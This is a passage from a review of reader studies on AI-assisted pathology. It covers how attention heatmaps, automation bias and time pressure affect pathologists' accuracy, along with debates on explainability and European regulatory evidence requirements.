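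With assistance, the pathologists detected 88.8% of carcinomas overall, up from 82.7% without it (p = 0.029 in a one-sided test). They missed about 35 in 312 readings instead of about 54, and they agreed with one another more often.

The model missed six of the 39 carcinomas, so there were 48 readings in which a pathologist saw a carcinoma alongside the model's wrong answer. The pathologist overruled the model in 29 of these readings and missed the carcinoma in the other 19. In five of those 19, the same pathologist had found the carcinoma when working unaided. All six slides carried low confidence scores, but the less experienced pathologists followed the model anyway. Two head and neck specialists also made mistakes on these slides, but they chose high-grade dysplasia, which is closer to carcinoma than the low-grade or normal diagnoses their colleagues accepted.

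Five is a small number of reversals, and pathologists sometimes change a diagnosis when they reread a difficult slide without AI. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also don't report whether the heatmaps highlighted the carcinoma on the six slides. If the heatmaps did, the pathologists had a clue to the model's mistake and didn't use it. If the heatmaps coloured the carcinoma blue, they may have helped to hide it. On one of the six slides, the carcinoma lay beneath a normal-looking surface, where a good heatmap could have been particularly useful.

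Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, asked 11 pathologists to distinguish two kinds of liver cancer on 80 slides, with and without AI. With AI, they selected an area of tumour, and the software returned a probability for each cancer and a class activation heatmap of the tissue most consistent with each. Average accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.4% with AI, but the change was not statistically significant.

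That small average combined two large effects in opposite directions. When the model was right, assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3, and when the model was wrong, assistance cut them to a quarter. A pathologist with a 90% chance of being right unaided would have a chance of about 97% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong. The table shows how accuracy varied with how hard the tumour was to classify. Grade 3 tumours are the hardest because they look least like the tissue they came from.

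| Tumour grade | Unaided, all cases | With AI, model right | With AI, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| 3 | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The last column probably exaggerates the harm, because the tumours the model misclassified may have been harder for people too. The odds ratios are a fairer measure, since they compare aided and unaided readings of the same cases. The pathologists still followed wrong answers from the model even though each map showed evidence for a particular diagnosis, which is an advantage over attention heatmaps.

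A radiography experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI's diagnosis. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first saw the plain image, then a heatmap, and finally the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. When the AI was right, participants were significantly more accurate at the last stage than at the first, but by then they had seen both kinds of feedback, so the gain can't be credited to the heatmap. One of the AI's wrong diagnoses came with 99.3% confidence, so confidence scores won't always provide the warning they did on the six larynx slides.

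### Marked regions and reading time

Other reader studies concern AI assistance in general, or software that marks suspicious tissue without using attention weights. They often report faster reading, which may be a real benefit, but pathologists may also save time by looking less carefully at unmarked tissue.

In the hospital trial in *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, two pathologists examined sentinel nodes with and without AI. They took an average of 3 minutes 41 seconds with AI and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it, even though the AI sessions included more slides. Sensitivity was 60% with AI and 55.8% without, and the largest gains were for micrometastases and isolated tumour cells. The trial was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of patients may have affected the results.

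The commercial lymph-node tool in *AI for pathologists* reduced mean reading time from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds a slide. Adding an antibody stain instead of AI reduced it to 26.2 seconds, although staining costs more and delays the result.

Two smaller studies show how uncertain such time savings can be. For *LVI-PathNet*, two pathologists looked for lung cancer that had invaded vessels. They averaged 122.4 seconds a slide when the software had marked the invasion and 150 seconds when it hadn't. But the marked and unmarked slides were different slides. All six marked slides contained invasion, while four of the ten unmarked ones did not. Slides without invasion can take longer to read because a pathologist has to search the whole slide instead of stopping at the first invaded vessel.

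In *A domain knowledge enhanced yield based deep learning classifier identifies perineural invasion*, two pathologists looked for mouth cancer around nerves on ten slides. AI reduced their total times by 15% and 24%, but 8 of the 20 readings took longer with it. On one slide, both pathologists took more than three times as long. On another, a pathologist who had missed the invasion found it because of the AI. Some of the extra time may therefore be useful, if pathologists use it to check what the software has marked.

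### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly, even when one's own judgement was better. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with AI. The display showed the AI's estimate, marks on the detected cells and some example images, but no attention heatmap. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

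With AI, the average error in experts' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. But laboratories often need to know whether a sample reaches a threshold, such as the 25% tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing. Experts followed the AI from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, and from the wrong side to the right side in only 29.

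An expert doesn't have to accept the AI's number to make this mistake. Rosbach and colleagues treat the final estimate F as a mixture of the expert's unaided estimate I and the AI's advice A:

F = (1 − w) I + w A

The weight an expert gives the AI's estimate, w, is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert copies it. In the fitted model, the expert's own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose a sample contains 30% tumour cells, which the expert estimates correctly unaided, and the AI's estimate is 10%. If w is 0.5, the expert's final estimate is 20%, which is below the threshold even though the expert rejected the AI's figure as much too low.

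Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Harmful reversals were equally common in both conditions, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a pathologist's confidence in an AI-aided diagnosis is a poor sign that the judgement was independent.

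The experiment may overstate the AI's influence, because everyone worked unaided first and nobody repeated the task without AI. Some of the 38 would probably have changed sides on a second look anyway.

In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), the chief medical officer of a pathology software company recommends attention maps as a remedy for automation bias, arguing that visible reasoning is easier to challenge. Casu cites no test of this. Some pathologists in the larynx study followed wrong AI answers despite having an attention heatmap, as did some experts in the tumour-cell experiment despite having marked cells. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the explanations may have prevented some errors. But Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite a mammography study suggesting that more explanation does not reduce over-reliance.

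Casu also describes the 7% as the share of initially correct judgements that the AI overturned. But Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues first reported the figure, in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), and they calculated it from all 560 aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right. The rate must have been higher among the cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong.

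### Explanations that look right

Pathologists find an AI's mistake harder to notice when it matches their own. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) studied this confirmation bias with the same tumour-cell task. When the AI's advice was close to an expert's wrong estimate, the expert tended to follow it more closely and feel more confident. Time pressure weakened this effect, although it increased reliance on the AI overall. The paper also cites an experiment on labelling dividing cells, in which experts failed to reject a significant number of false labels planted by researchers.

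In *The Explainability Paradox*, Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022) studied how users in digital pathology interact with five kinds of explanation, including heatmaps, example images and estimates of the model's uncertainty. The task was counting cells that stain for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. They concluded that developers face dilemmas. Some of the same researchers later warned, in the review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), that different methods often produce different heatmaps for one image. Pathologists seldom know which method made a map or what its limitations are, and may read an ambiguous map as support for an opinion they have already formed.

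Plass and colleagues argue that pathologists need explanations most when they disagree with the AI and have to decide which of them is right. A static heatmap helps little here, because the pathologist can't use it to check how the AI's answer would change if a region looked different or were absent. They propose interactive displays that let users check this and correct mistakes, for instance by clicking on a cell the software has misclassified. The removal test could provide part of this if the software let a pathologist outline some tissue and rerun the model without it.

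Choosing maps by how well they match experts' outlines could make confirmation bias worse. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* compared several methods, none of them attention, on 2,847 small images with expert annotations. GradCAM++, a form of class activation map, had the highest overlap when used with the best-performing network, with an average IoU of 0.52. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had 0.46.

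Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that SHAP was the most faithful method in the same study, and concludes that developers must choose between maps that look right to people and maps that reflect the model's calculation. The choice is less stark than that, because the difference in overlap between GradCAM++ and SHAP was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The study did not measure how the maps affected pathologists' decisions, so it does not show which method would help them more.

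### The reason that a viewer supplies

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes the best-known argument against using heatmaps for individual patients. A heatmap shows where the model found something important but not what it found there. The viewer has to guess, and tends to assume the model noticed what a competent doctor would have. Red on a tumour therefore reassures the pathologist even if the model responded to the colour of the stain or a fold in the tissue rather than the shape of the nuclei.

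In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to this and six other criticisms, and say that this one applies mostly to certain kinds of data, such as images. When an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, a doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason, but when a heatmap singles out a kidney, nobody knows whether the model has recognised a kidney. Their reply therefore defends explanations in general but accepts the criticism of heatmaps.

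They also argue that misuse is no reason to give up a tool. Researchers often misunderstand p-values, and the answer is to train them better rather than abandon significance tests. Training may well help, but in the larynx study the less experienced pathologists still disregarded the low confidence scores, even though they had brief instruction from a video tutorial and a written guide.

Cinà and colleagues have a more persuasive reply to critics who say that doctors need only clinical evidence that a tool works, as with drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. They answer that developers can provide both evidence and explanations, and that explanations can expose an implausible model before anyone spends money on a trial. Ghassemi similarly thinks explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws, according to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's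 report on one of Ghassemi's talks. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* objects to requiring after-the-fact explanations from opaque models, and notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared in the United States already use such models.

A removal test addresses only part of the objection from Ghassemi and colleagues. If the shortcut lies inside the tumour, as in the BRAF example, the map can pass the test and the pathologist will still supply the wrong reason for the model's prediction.

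### Two errors on one slide

Suppose a lymph-node slide contains two tumour deposits, A, which is 0.15 mm across, and B, which is 1 mm across. The model gives a 98% probability of metastasis, and its heatmap is red on A and blue on B. But the prediction depends on the colour of the stain, because most of the positive training slides came from a laboratory whose slides are slightly redder. If someone removed both deposits and ran the model again, the probability would still be 98%.

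The pathologist examines the red area, finds tumour cells and concludes that the model can recognise tumour. This conclusion does no harm on this slide, because the model's answer is correct. It does harm later, when the model calls a paler-stained slide from another laboratory negative and the pathologist, reassured by a series of convincing maps, gives it only a quick look. The blue-square experiment shows that a trained model can produce maps of this kind.

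B is still blue. If the pathologist passes over it and reports only A, the diagnosis will be isolated tumour cells, which count as node-negative. But B is a micrometastasis, so the patient is node-positive. The model's answer, "metastasis", doesn't reveal the mistake, since it seems to fit what the pathologist found.

Each error needs its own remedy. Reading the whole slide before turning on the heatmap would give the pathologist a fair chance of finding B, but wouldn't reveal that the model relies on the stain. Removing the tumour and rerunning the model would reveal that reliance, but only if someone had already found B and removed it too. Improving the map so that B is also red would stop the pathologist from missing B, but would make the reliance on the stain even harder to suspect, because all the tumour on the slide would be highlighted.

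A pathologist can learn more from a heatmap that looks strange than from one that looks reassuring. On test_066, the model gave a negative answer and its heatmap showed fat in red, which would give a pathologist good reason to distrust the model. A heatmap that shows tumour in red does not give a comparable reason to stop checking.

### What each use of a heatmap requires

Some people use a heatmap to decide where to look. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) describes heatmaps as a screening tool that helps pathologists "filter out unrelated areas". A map used this way has to cover small tumour deposits well, but it doesn't have to explain the prediction. Using it this way also requires evidence about how carefully people search the tissue it leaves dark.

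Suppose a pathologist working unaided finds 80% of small deposits. With the map, the same pathologist finds 95% of the highlighted ones, but only 60% of the dark ones because of a more hurried search. If the map highlights a share c of the deposits, the pathologist finds

0.95c + 0.60(1 − c)

of them. This exceeds 80% only if c is above 0.57. A map that highlighted 40% of the deposits would reduce the share found to 74%. If the pathologist searched the dark tissue as carefully as before, any coverage would help. These percentages are invented, but a reader study could measure the real ones by recording separately how often pathologists find highlighted and dark deposits.

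False alarms matter less for this use, provided they are not too frequent. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes a study in which pathologists considered some false-positive alerts useful because the marked areas deserved another look or an extra stain. The same review cites a small study in which pathologists were willing to trust AI whether or not it was accurate, so they may not dismiss every false alarm.

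Developers and hospitals can also use heatmaps to audit a model before anyone relies on it. An auditor doesn't have to trust any single map, because they can test any suspicion it raises. The maps need to come from a large random sample that includes normal slides and slides the model got wrong. If a shortcut is visible on 5% of slides, four randomly chosen maps have only a 19% chance of including at least one of those slides, whereas 60 maps have a 95% chance. Attention heatmaps can give an auditor a reason to reject a model, but they can't show that it is free of shortcuts, because a shortcut may not be visible on any map. Removal tests are therefore still necessary.

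Justifying one patient's diagnosis is the most demanding use of a heatmap. The map has to be faithful for that slide and show which tissue counted for and against the model's answer. This use also requires evidence that heatmaps help pathologists tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. If a map makes them accept more of both, it has increased their trust without improving their judgement.

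The three-way comparison of unaided reading, the model's answer alone, and the answer with a heatmap could measure this, but only if the test includes enough wrong answers. A model with 97% accuracy makes about three mistakes on 100 slides. Researchers could add more of its mistakes to the test, but participants who notice many errors may become more suspicious of the model than they would be in ordinary work.

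### What approved products display

The approved products described in *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* mostly show something other than attention. Paige Prostate, certified by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), highlights areas with a high probability of cancer. Visiopharm's software, certified in Europe, outlines possible metastases in traffic-light colours, with red for the cut-off that best balances sensitivity and specificity. MSIntuit, also certified in Europe, predicts microsatellite instability and highlights the tiles with the most predictive scores. These tiles are often outside the tumour, so a pathologist who expected red to mean cancer would misread the map.

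The same review also uses "attention heatmaps" for maps made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that doesn't require attention weights.

Whether the pathologist must read the rest of the slide depends on the product's approved use and on how its developers tested it, not on the display. If the pathologists in the supporting study read every slide in full and used the marks only as a second check, the study provides little evidence about whether skipping unmarked tissue is safe.

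Under European rules, the evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on the product's stated purpose. Plass and colleagues explain that AI for diagnosing slides counts as an in vitro diagnostic device, so the manufacturer has to demonstrate its scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance. They argue that a black box can't meet the scientific validity requirement, because the manufacturer has to show why the output is linked to the disease. For Ki-67 software, they recommend marking every tumour nucleus as positive or negative and calculating the percentage from those marks. A pathologist can then check and count the marks to reproduce the result, which isn't possible with the colours of an attention heatmap.
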